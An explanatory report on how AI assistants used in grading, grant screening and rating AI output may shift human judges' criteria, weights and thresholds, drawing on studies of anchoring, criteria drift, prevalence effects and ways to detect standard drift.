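# How AI-assisted evaluation changes the standards human judges use

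## What does it mean for a judge's standards to move toward an AI assistant's?

In assisted evaluation, an AI system gives a human judge scores, labels, criteria, critiques or reasons before or during the judging. The person still gives the verdict, such as a grade, a label or a decision to accept or reject. Schools, funders and the companies that build AI models do some of their judging this way, usually because they have more material than people can read carefully.

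Help from an AI assistant may affect the quality of a judge's individual verdicts, and it may also slowly change the standards the judge uses. A teacher who has seen an assistant's marks on several hundred essays might start to look for different things in an essay, or to expect more of it, and might keep doing so when the assistant is unavailable. The teacher's standard, meaning everything the teacher judges by, would then have moved.

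### Three judges and their assistants

*Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites an estimate that grading and feedback take up 40% of teaching time. To save some of that time, a teacher can give a marking scheme to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A vocational institute teacher interviewed in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) did roughly this, and adopted the model's suggestions when they looked feasible.

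Grant screeners struggle with the volume of applications. MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social ventures, received more than 2,200 applications for its 2024 competitions, and its staff typically screen out about half before outside judges see any. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested an AI assistant for this step on 48 applications. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended a pass or fail on each of five criteria, and 228 screeners made the decisions while a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no advice, recommendations alone, or recommendations with a written rationale.

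Funders differ widely in how much they let AI evaluate proposals. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has piloted an algorithm that flags immature proposals and suggests their removal to a human overseer, as Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) lets reviewers polish their prose with AI but forbids them to use it to assess merit, even with a model on their own computer. A British cybersecurity funding call used AI to reject half the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, promised to reassess all the rejected applications, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reports. The British screening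 was automated evaluation, so there was no human screener whose standards could drift toward the AI's.

The last of the three judges rates the output of AI models. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those answers are getting harder to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers whether sentences from Gemini, Google's model, were factually accurate. Some of the workers had an AI fact-checker, which showed search results, quotations, reasoning, a label or a confidence score, depending on the version. The fact-checker alone agreed with the reference labels on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help.

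That gap explains much of the interest among AI developers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term now also covers methods that use AI to help people supervise AI work they could not easily judge alone. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable model scored about 10 percentage points higher on hard multiple-choice questions than the model did, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. Only ten people took part, and the analysis excluded two of them. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to write critiques of computer code. Contractors working with these critics caught about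 as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading lab using such oversight protocols in production.

AI-assisted evaluation assumes that human judges have their own standards. If a judge's idea of a good answer comes from the assistant, the judge's rating adds little information to the assistant's.

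### The parts of a standard

A standard has four parts, and an assistant could affect any one of them while leaving the rest alone.

One part of a judge's standards is their criteria, the features that count for or against a piece of work. Stanford Impact Labs, a research funder, showed its decision makers AI-written reports on applicants shortly before they finalized a shortlist. According to its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, the reports raised considerations that the human reviewers had not flagged. A consideration raised about one proposal becomes a criterion only when the reviewer starts checking for it in the next proposal.

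People can share a criterion and still mean different things by it. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 practitioners at IBM to write criteria for whether an office party invitation was inclusive. Some wanted the email to mention every holiday, and others wanted it to mention none. One participant took inclusiveness to be about money and checked that gifts stayed within a $40 budget. An evaluator's reading of a criterion is what they accept as an instance of it.

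A judge's standards also include weights, which determine how much each criterion contributes to the overall judgment. Human and AI evaluators can use the same criteria but weight them differently. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), a study of ratings of research ideas, warns that an uncalibrated AI evaluator can diverge from people both in its rating on each dimension and in how it weights the dimensions.

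The threshold is the level at which work passes. Markers who differ in severity have, in effect, different thresholds, and *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) contains a large difference of this kind. Human markers gave a set of essays 66.3 on average. An AI model gave them 52.4, or 53.6 when it also had the marking scheme. A pass mark of 60 would sit comfortably below the average human mark and well above the average AI one. The AI's average rose to 64.0 only when the researchers added five example scripts from across the range of human marks. The written scheme closed about one mark of the gap and the examples closed about ten, so most of what made the human markers more lenient was evidently not in the scheme. (The AI's marks were also more spread out before it had the examples, so severity was not the only difference.)

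### Two standards, two proposals

A simple model puts the four parts together. Give each proposal a number from 0 to 10 on every criterion, multiply each number by the weight of its criterion, and add up the results. The proposal passes if the total reaches the threshold:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the proposal passes if score ≥ T

The criteria determine which features x appear in the sum. How a judge interprets a criterion determines the number a proposal gets on it. The weights are the w's, and the threshold is T.

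Suppose a screener and an AI assistant both look at originality, rigour and completeness, and both pass proposals at 6. The screener's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. (The AI need not contain any such numbers. Its weights are simply those that best reproduce its scores.)

| Proposal | Originality | Rigour | Completeness | Score by the screener's weights | Score by the AI's weights |
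|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6.1 (pass) | 4.6 (fail) |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5.3 (fail) | 6.8 (pass) |

The AI and the screener pass opposite proposals, although they use the same criteria, give each proposal the same ratings on those criteria, and apply the same threshold. The AI's score minus the screener's is always 0.3 × (completeness − originality). They therefore give the same score to any proposal that is as complete as it is original, and no one could tell from a batch of such proposals that their standards differ.

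If the screener's weights move gradually toward the AI's, Proposal A's score drops below 6 after 7% of the distance, while Proposal B's doesn't reach 6 until 47%. Between those points, the screener rejects both. Because a small shift can change the verdict on a borderline case while a much larger one leaves another verdict unchanged, the number of changed verdicts is a poor measure of how far a standard has moved.

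It also doesn't reliably show which part has moved. A screener who kept the old weights but judged originality more strictly, giving A a 7 instead of an 8, would score it 5.6 overall and reject it. A screener who changed only the threshold, from 6 to 6.5, would also reject it. Telling these cases apart requires, among other things, estimating the weights from many judgments.

In practice, some screening uses a separate threshold for each criterion instead of a weighted sum. At MIT Solve, an application that fails any one of the five criteria is rejected, however well it does on the others. Lane and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold at a score of 75% on every criterion. They concede that the figure is somewhat arbitrary; they chose it because the organisers wanted to eliminate more than half of the applications. With that threshold, 20 of the 48 applications passed.

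Human judges also don't share a single standard for an AI to depart from. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, compared AI scores with experts' scores on 2,267 British grant applications, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, while reviewers' scores had an average correlation of only 0.24 with each other. Some of that disagreement must be noise, but on these numbers the model agreed with a typical reviewer nearly as much as another reviewer did. Funding panel members' scores correlated at 0.38 with one another and at 0.14 with the model's, which suggests that the panels had more of a shared standard and that the model did not share it.

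### Following advice and changing a standard

Suppose the screener sees proposal A with the AI's score of 4.6 next to it, and rejects it. The screener may have just followed advice on one item. The proposal still looks good enough to them, but the AI has been right before and time is limited. In that case, the screener's standard has not changed.

Another possibility is that the judge's standard changes, but only while the judge is using the assistant. After an afternoon of reading AI comments about missing budgets and vague timelines, a judge may give completeness more weight in every decision, including decisions about proposals the AI hasn't commented on. Once the judge stops using the assistant, completeness returns to its earlier weight.

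Carry-over is an effect of assistance on judgments the evaluator later makes without it. For example, the screener, working alone a month later, might reject another proposal much like A because it now seems too incomplete to fund. If the screener would have passed that proposal before ever using the assistant, the assistance has carried over. This is the outcome that matters most for anyone who relies on human judges as an independent check. It is also the hardest to infer from a changed verdict, since anchoring (the pull of a value seen first on the judgment that follows) could lead the screener to reject A while using the assistant without any lasting change.

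In the MIT Solve study, screeners without advice agreed with GPT-4's recommendation 54% of the time, compared with 73% for those given bare recommendations and 75% for those also given rationales. Most of the increase came from applications that GPT-4 recommended failing, where agreement rose from 38% to around 60% with bare recommendations and around 65% with rationales. Screeners could have produced these numbers either by adopting a stricter standard from GPT-4 or by keeping their own standard and deferring to its advice. Even the screeners without advice could open an AI-written summary of each application, so the study compares more AI assistance with less.

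The extra agreement is not necessarily bad. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later paper on the experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that screening with either kind of advice outperformed screening without it. They also found signs that the written rationales may have led people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

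Overreliance on AI is easier to identify in fact-checking because raters' answers can be compared with a reference answer. Jain and colleagues could therefore conclude that labels and confidence scores made raters rely on the AI too much, while search results and quotations alone did not. This finding is about following advice, and it is harder to tell whether a judge's standards have moved too far toward the AI's, because nobody has a reference answer for questions such as how much originality should count in a grant proposal.

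### Criteria drift

Standards also move without an assistant's influence. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching people use their tool EvalGen, which helps developers check large numbers of outputs from a language model. GPT-4 proposes criteria, and the developer edits them. The developer then gives a thumbs up or down to a sample of outputs, and EvalGen selects the automatic checks that best match those grades.

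Nine practitioners who had built products on language models responded to a Twitter post and tried the tool over Zoom. Each used it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The standard task was to evaluate how well GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, identified and described well-known people and things in 100 tweets.

The researchers saw that people needed criteria to grade outputs, but needed to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, started with the rule that everything the model extracted had to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of it be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said while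 trying to decide what to do about hashtags.

Much of this movement is a normal part of careful judging. Someone who writes a rubric before seeing any of the work has to guess what the work will contain. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often update their rubrics as common errors emerge, and that courts never completely settle their criteria because new cases keep arriving. Judges who refuse to change their standards can end up giving grades they don't believe. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad.

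Other researchers have also encountered criteria drift. *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight practitioners about a similar tool. One of them struggled because the tool required criteria before it showed any output. By 2026, designers of new evaluation tools were treating criteria drift as a known fact and designing for it, as in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) and *RubricCraft* (2026).

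Still, drift does not necessarily improve a judge's standards. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over successive rounds grew more familiar with their criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another. Even the proper-noun change could be described less favorably, as two people lowering their standards to suit the model's output.

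The EvalGen study is also small, and it had no comparison group working without the tool. All nine participants asked for GPT-4's suggested criteria at some point, and eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted. GPT-4 may have guessed well, or people who had not yet made up their minds may have recognised their own views in the first decent list they saw. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

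Criteria drift can go in any direction, and it counts as drift toward the assistant when it leaves the evaluator's standard closer to the assistant's. In the screener's case, the gaps between the screener's weights and the AI's initially add up to 0.6. After reading many thorough but dull proposals, the screener might decide that originality deserves 0.6 and completeness only 0.1. The total gap would then grow to 0.8, which is drift away from the assistant. If the screener instead ends up giving 0.35 to each, the total gap falls to 0.3, which is drift toward the assistant. The assistant may not have caused that change, since reading several original proposals that lacked budgets could have had the same effect.

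Ashktorab and colleagues' study comes closer to a case where the assistant persuades judges to change their standards. Participants could enter the result they expected for each output before seeing the AI's verdict and explanation. Some went back midway and changed their expected results to match the AI's, often because the explanation had convinced them. One participant reported that the AI had been more accurate "on my own faithfulness metric" and had exposed gaps in a quick first assessment. That person may have kept the same standard and applied it more carefully. Another found the model "opinionated" and complained that it did not enforce the participant's criteria. If the second participant had given in and changed an answer to match the AI's, the change would have looked the same in the log as the first participant's.

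## How can an assistant's standard become the evaluator's own?

Psychologists have studied several processes that could move a judge's standard toward an AI assistant's, most of them long before such assistants existed. A judge may start from the AI's score, look only at what it comments on, borrow its wording, learn from its corrections, see a different mix of work because of it, or have an employer who rewards agreeing with it. These processes would change different parts of a standard, and some of the changes should disappear once the judge stops using the assistant. Much of the evidence comes from people estimating quantities or sorting coloured dots, so applying it to essays and proposals is partly guesswork.

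### Starting from the AI's number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. People watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65, so the difference between the medians was about 36% of the difference between two plainly random numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

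Later research mostly supports the basic finding. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large and remains so after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. The effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number, when it concerns a different dimension from the one being judged, or when people have incentives to be accurate.

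An AI's score is a more tempting anchor than a number from a wheel of fortune, because it is on the right scale and the evaluator has some reason to trust it. Experience may not protect evaluators much. *Anchoring effect* describes a study by Englich and Mussweiler in which sentencing demands influenced trial judges who averaged more than 15 years of experience. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns of the same problem when a person sees an AI judge's score and then confirms or corrects it. It cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which seeing the machine's judgment first usually led people to agree with it, even when it was wrong.

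Whether any of this changes a standard depends on why anchoring happens, and psychologists still disagree about that.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. A screener who sees the AI's 4.6 next to proposal A would move up from 4.6 and settle on the first score that seemed reasonable, perhaps 5.4. If the next proposal has no AI score, the screener has nothing to adjust from, so the effect should disappear.

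Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested one consequence of this explanation, which is that people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either double or half the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after the high hints than after the low ones. A time limit cut the median time people took from 266 seconds to 124, but it did not make the anchoring significantly stronger. (People with the time limit didn't report feeling more hurried, which makes this a weaker test than it looks.)

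A rival explanation, selective accessibility, attributes anchoring to the comparison with the anchor. To decide whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin is taller than 150 metres, a person imagines it being that tall and recalls things that fit. Those things are still easy to recall when the person then estimates the actual height. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 32 students, who compared one dimension of the Gate or of Cologne Cathedral with a high or low number. Some then estimated the same dimension, and others a different one, such as the Gate's width instead of its height. High and low numbers led to estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart on the same dimension but only 0.24 apart on a different one. If the number alone were responsible, the two gaps should have been about equal. With only about eight students in each condition,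 though, their exact sizes are unreliable.

Chapman and Johnson (1999) similarly proposed that an anchor makes people think more about the features an item shares with the anchor and less about the features that set it apart. After seeing a low AI score, a screener would think of the missing budget more easily than the original idea. That would change how much weight the screener gives each feature, as well as the final score. Since people can remember what they have thought about, this kind of anchoring could last.

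Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's scale distortion theory, published in 2012, implies the opposite. They argued that an anchor changes how people use numbers but not their impression of the item. Someone who has just thought about a light animal may give a lower estimate of a giraffe's weight in pounds, yet picture the same giraffe. Similarly, a teacher who has just seen a run of AI marks in the 50s might give 60 to an essay that would have received 70 last week, and think just as well of it. Some students could still fail as a result if the pass mark is fixed. But because the teacher's opinion of the essays hasn't changed, the marks should recover once the teacher is no longer thinking about the AI's numbers.

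Scale distortion cannot easily explain all anchoring. *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports experiments in which anchors still influenced estimates after people had answered twelve other questions with different values on the same scale. The last number people considered before estimating had little effect.

*Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (Yoon and Fong, 2019) measured how long anchoring lasts. Each participant drew a random price and said whether they would pay it for each of six products. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something. Among the 150 students who finished the study, each extra dollar in the random price raised the stated maximum by 24 cents at first and by 12 cents four or eight weeks later. Most of them couldn't remember the price by then, and the effect did not depend on whether they remembered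 it.

So anchoring seems to be partly a temporary distortion and partly a lasting change. But the students valued the same six products every time, so the experiment can't show whether the lasting part was a change in their standard. A teacher whose standard had changed would also mark new essays differently.

Yoon and Fong also note that in earlier studies, anchoring on general-knowledge questions lasted a week, but not if people had been mentally busy when they considered the anchor. If that holds for AI scores, the scores could have a more lasting influence on a judge who thinks carefully about each one than on a judge who accepts them with little thought. Selective accessibility would explain this pattern, but Röseler and colleagues consider it falsified by later experiments, which leaves no well-supported explanation of why anchoring can last.

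### Looking where the critique points

A critique affects judgment by directing attention. An evaluator who reads that a proposal has no budget and a vague timeline will look for those two problems, find them, and have less time left for anything the critique didn't mention. After enough critiques like this, the evaluator may begin every review by checking the budget.

People who are looking for one thing can miss something else, even when it is obvious. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't see it, although eye tracking showed that most of these had looked straight at it.

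The screener from the earlier example gives originality half of the total weight. Suppose the AI's critiques never discuss originality, and the screener stops assessing it and gives every proposal a neutral 5 for originality. Proposal A's total score falls from 6.1 to 4.6, and proposal B's rises from 5.3 to 5.8. The screener would still sincerely say that originality matters most, but originality no longer affects any decision.

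Critiques can also lead people to consider more than they otherwise would, as the AI reports at Stanford Impact Labs did. An evaluator who would have considered only two things without help risks little by reading a critique that names four.

The shift in attention should fade when the critiques stop, unless the evaluator has made a habit of checking for the faults the assistant named. That habit seems more likely to form if it keeps naming the same few faults than if its critiques vary.

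### Borrowing ready-made wording

A teacher who writes a rubric from scratch has to think of the criteria, describe them, and work out what separates good work from excellent work. Editing an AI's draft is much easier, because the teacher only has to decide whether each line is acceptable. Many different lines would be acceptable, so the AI's version tends to stay even when the teacher would never have written it. Omissions are harder to fix, since nothing in the draft shows that a criterion is missing.

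In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed how easily people overlook such gaps. They gave people a chart of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame, with a final category for all other problems. People who saw the full chart put about 8% of failures in that category. Others saw a chart without several of the main causes and should have put about 47% there, but they put about 14%.

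AI drafts seem to have the same effect. Choi and colleagues (2024) found that experts who edited an AI's topic list ended up with lists much like the original.

People are less likely to disagree with a draft when doing so takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. When reviewers had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Their attitudes to AI mattered even more. Sceptics caught errors more reliably, while people who favoured automation relied on it too much. If the same is true of rubrics, two teachers editing the same draft could change it by quite different amounts.

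Borrowed wording mainly changes the criteria and how people read them. A phrase such as "engages critically with sources" also suggests what critical engagement looks like, especially if the AI has written a description of each level.

These changes can last a long time even if no one was persuaded. A department may keep using a rubric for years after it stops using the AI that wrote it. To find out whether the teachers' own standards had changed, someone would have to remove both the rubric and the AI.

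### Learning from steady corrections

Suppose a teacher marks each essay and then sees the AI's mark, which is usually about 5 points lower. The teacher may conclude that their marking is too generous and start giving lower marks. A human colleague who also marks 5 points lower on average would probably have less influence, because human marking is so inconsistent that the pattern is hard to see.

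As a rough guide, an average difference of d points stands out from random scatter of s points after about

n = (2s/d)²

essays, which is when the difference equals twice its standard error. If the gap between the teacher's marks and the AI's has a scatter of 5 points, the teacher could notice the AI's severity after about 4 essays. If the gap with the colleague has a scatter of 15 points, it would take about 36.

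This makes a consistent assistant easy to learn from, whether or not it is right. An evaluator picks up an error more efficiently from an AI that always undervalues unusual essays by the same amount than from a human marker who undervalues them only on some days. Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that people picked up more bias from a biased AI than from biased people. Some AIs give different marks each time they are run, and these lack the advantage of consistency.

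People can keep a threshold they learned from feedback after the feedback ends. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) trained novices to recognise blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Twelve of the novices then judged 360 images with feedback on every answer. Only 20% of the last 240 images showed blast cells, and these novices became reluctant to call a cell a blast.

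Then the feedback stopped and the share of blast cells went back up to 50%, but the novices stayed reluctant to say "blast". Their threshold averaged 0.89 on a scale where 0 means no leaning toward either answer and positive numbers mean a reluctance to say "blast". It showed no sign of recovering, averaging 0.83 over the first 60 of these images and 0.91 over the last 60. The novices were no better or worse at telling the cells apart, so the change was in their threshold.

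*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also reports persistent effects of feedback and of how common the disease is.

These findings only partly show that an assistant's standard can become the evaluator's own. The novices got accurate feedback on each answer, from which they could work out that blast cells were rare; they weren't copying a stricter teacher. The experiment took only about an hour, so it can't show whether a threshold would last through a month without the assistant. Rare blast cells also had a smaller effect on experts, who presumably already had firmer thresholds.

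Of all the routes, learning from steady corrections gives the clearest reason to expect evaluators to apply the assistant's standard to new work. Their threshold should shift first, because a constant gap between their judgments and the assistant's is enough to show that the assistant is stricter. Learning how the assistant weights different criteria takes more examples and attention, because evaluators have to notice that the gap is larger for some kinds of work than for others. After the assistant is gone, the new standard should last until other feedback changes it.

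### Seeing a different mix of work

Some assistants, such as the "la Caixa" Foundation's algorithm, help select which work reviewers see. If reviewers judge each proposal partly by comparing it with others they have seen, removing the weakest proposals changes what looks normal to them.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people do judge this way, even when they shouldn't. In the first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, after the first 200 dots, that share fell in stages to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

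The effect persisted even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The payment made the shift smaller, but the instruction alone did not. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

The researchers then asked people to act as members of an ethics board and decide whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. They had either broadened their reading of "unethical" or lowered their threshold for rejecting a proposal, and the experiment can't show which.

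Reviewers who see only the proposals an AI has passed might become stricter in the same way, but they would not necessarily move toward the AI's standard. If the AI removes every proposal below 5 and a reviewer's own threshold is 6, the reviewer might respond to the stronger proposals by raising the threshold to 6.5, which would widen the gap from 1 point to 1.5.

Feedback can reverse the shift. According to Lyu and colleagues, people who learn after each answer whether they were right usually become more reluctant to report a rare target, as their own participants did. Without feedback, the participants showed little or no such shift. Other studies without feedback, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, had mixed results. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* notes findings that the effect depends on social context. So an AI that quietly removes bad proposals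 could make reviewers more likely to find fault with the rest, but if it also comments on each of their decisions, it could make them less likely to do so.

Such shifts should reverse when the mix of work returns to normal. If people are only comparing each item with the last few they saw, the reversal could happen within one session.

### Fitting in with the group

People also take standards from each other, particularly when they have nothing else to judge by. In the 1930s, the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied this using the autokinetic effect, in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who judged the movement alone each settled into their own range of estimates. When Sherif put them in groups of two or three, their estimates converged. People who started in a group and later judged alone mostly kept the group's range.

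*The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (Jacobs and Campbell, 1961) tested how long an arbitrary norm could survive. People judging alone thought a light moved just under 4 inches on average. The researchers planted group members who said it moved about 16 inches, then replaced one member at a time with a newcomer. After the last planted member had left, the groups' estimates stayed above the solo average for another four or five rounds of replacements, though they drifted back toward it.

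An AI assistant could start a norm in much the same way. A team might adjust its marking to the AI's, stop using the AI, and then train new markers to match the team. The new markers would adopt part of the AI's standard without ever having used the AI. But essays give markers more information to judge by than a light in a dark room does, and experienced teachers already have their own standards, so norms that start with an AI would probably be weaker than Sherif's, at least among those teachers.

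Employers could add to the pressure by scoring raters on how often they agree with the AI, or by requiring a written reason whenever they override it. Having to give a reason makes disagreeing take more effort, as the compulsory corrections did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Raters may then agree more often without changing their private standards, and go back to their own verdicts when the rule ends.

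Scoring raters on their agreement with an AI amounts to training them in the AI's standard if they must answer before seeing its answer, because they can then score well only by learning to predict it. If they see the AI's answer first, they can copy it and learn nothing. Raters can predict the AI's answers without believing in its standard, but after months of doing so they may have had little practice using any other.

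Several of these processes can operate at once, and all of them can produce the same rise in agreement while the assistant is in use. They should differ more in which part of the standard changes and in what happens after the evaluator stops using the assistant.

| Route | What should move | After the assistance ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, through adjustment or scale distortion | Scores only | Fades quickly |
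| Anchoring, through selective accessibility | Weights, for the item at hand | Can last for items already judged; unknown for new ones |
| Attention to named faults | Weights, sometimes criteria | Fades unless checking has become a habit |
| Ready-made wording | Criteria and their reading | Lasts as long as the rubric stays in use |
| Steady corrections | Threshold first, then weights | Lasts until other feedback replaces it |
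| A different mix of work | Threshold or reading, not always toward the AI | Reverses when the old mix returns |
| Group norms | Threshold and reading | Lasts, but weakens as members leave |
| Pay or rules that favour agreement | Verdicts only, unless raters must predict the AI | Ends with the pay or the rule |

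## How could one show that standards have moved, and not only verdicts?

Counting how often an evaluator's verdicts match the AI's is the easiest way to look for the AI's influence, but agreement can rise for several reasons, most of which don't change the evaluator's standard.

Suppose a screener and an AI each make the right decision on 70% of proposals, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 58 of every 100 proposals, because both are right on 49 and both are wrong on 9. If the screener then copies the AI on 10 of the 42 proposals where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 68. It also rises to 68 if both improve separately until each is right 80% of the time, or if a developer tunes the AI to the screener's past decisions until 10 of the 42 disagreements disappear, with no change in the screener.

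*Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps describe the copying by distinguishing between people's ability to tell good advice from bad and their readiness to accept advice of any quality. People who only become readier to accept advice will agree with the AI more often, and their results will improve if the AI is better than they are. Agreement among human raters is no more reliable as evidence than agreement with the AI if the raters have all seen the same AI suggestions.

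Better evidence comes from judgments that evaluators make alone, analysed so that changes in different parts of the standard can be told apart.

### Judging the same work again

If a teacher gives an unchanged essay 70 in March and 62 in June, the essay can't be the reason. Testing programmes have used control items on this principle for years. In US national school tests, scorers mark a set of answers from an earlier assessment along with the new ones, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). This checks whether the programme's standard has held, but that standard can change simply because different people are scoring. To study individual evaluators, researchers have to get the same people to mark the old work again.

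Another kind of control item has a known score. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that some programmes include answers experts have already scored among those they give raters, and may retrain or dismiss raters whose scores differ too much from the experts'. Such items would reveal drift toward an AI only if they included work on which the AI and the experts disagree.

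The choice of old work to rescore can create the appearance of drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the same scoring can look stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending on which work is rescored. Suppose, as an extreme case, that scoring is so noisy that half of any batch gets a 1 and half gets a 2, whatever the original scores. If 90% of the rescored work originally got a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the scorers seem to have become stricter. If 80% originally got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they seem to have become more lenient. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) found that the share of work that gets the same score both times can mislead in a similar way.

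Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy uses second scores, which other scorers gave to some papers during the first assessment. For example, the analyst takes papers that first got a 2 and compares their new scores with those second scores. If both average 1.5, there is no sign of drift.

Studies of AI assistants could easily run into this problem if researchers choose as control items the essays on which a teacher's mark was furthest from the AI's. Those essays leave the most room for movement, but some of the marks were far from the AI's partly by chance. When the teacher marks the essays again, the new marks will tend to be closer to the AI's, even if the teacher has never seen the AI's marks. Researchers can avoid this if they choose control items by their features, before anyone has scored them.

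Memory can hide a real change, because a teacher who recognises an essay may repeat the old mark to be consistent.

Health researchers have a harder version of the same task, because they ask patients to rate their own quality of life, and illness can change what patients mean by a good life. They call this change response shift. The term goes back to a 1979 study, described in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, although in interviews they called the course beneficial. The researchers suspected that the course had changed what people counted as dogmatic. They proposed asking people after the course to rate their earlier selves, so that both ratings would use the new standard.

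*Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) divides response shift into changes in people's internal standards of measurement, in their priorities, and in what they take the concept to mean. These correspond roughly to an evaluator's threshold, weights, and criteria, including how the evaluator interprets them. The paper examined 11 methods for detecting such changes and found that none was best and all left room for other explanations. Asking people to rate their earlier selves, for example, depends on accurate memory. Evaluators can rely less on memory because they can reread the essay.

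### Recovering the weights

A lower mark on a control item could come from a change in any part of the standard. To isolate the weights, researchers can collect an evaluator's scores on many pieces of work and find the weights that best reproduce them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to compare organisations with language models:

overall score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + error

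This is the earlier weighted sum plus a constant, b, for general leniency. If two proposals differ only by 2 points of originality and the screener scores them 1 point apart, originality has a weight of 0.5. Regression estimates the weights from many proposals that differ in several ways at once.

People probably don't add up features in their heads, but research reviewed in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that formulas like this predict their judgments well. The research also found that people judge less consistently when they have more features to consider, so weights should be easier to recover in a study with three criteria than in one with eight.

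The features also have to vary separately, or researchers cannot tell which of them the screener is rewarding. They can ensure this by writing or selecting proposals that combine high originality with low completeness, and the reverse.

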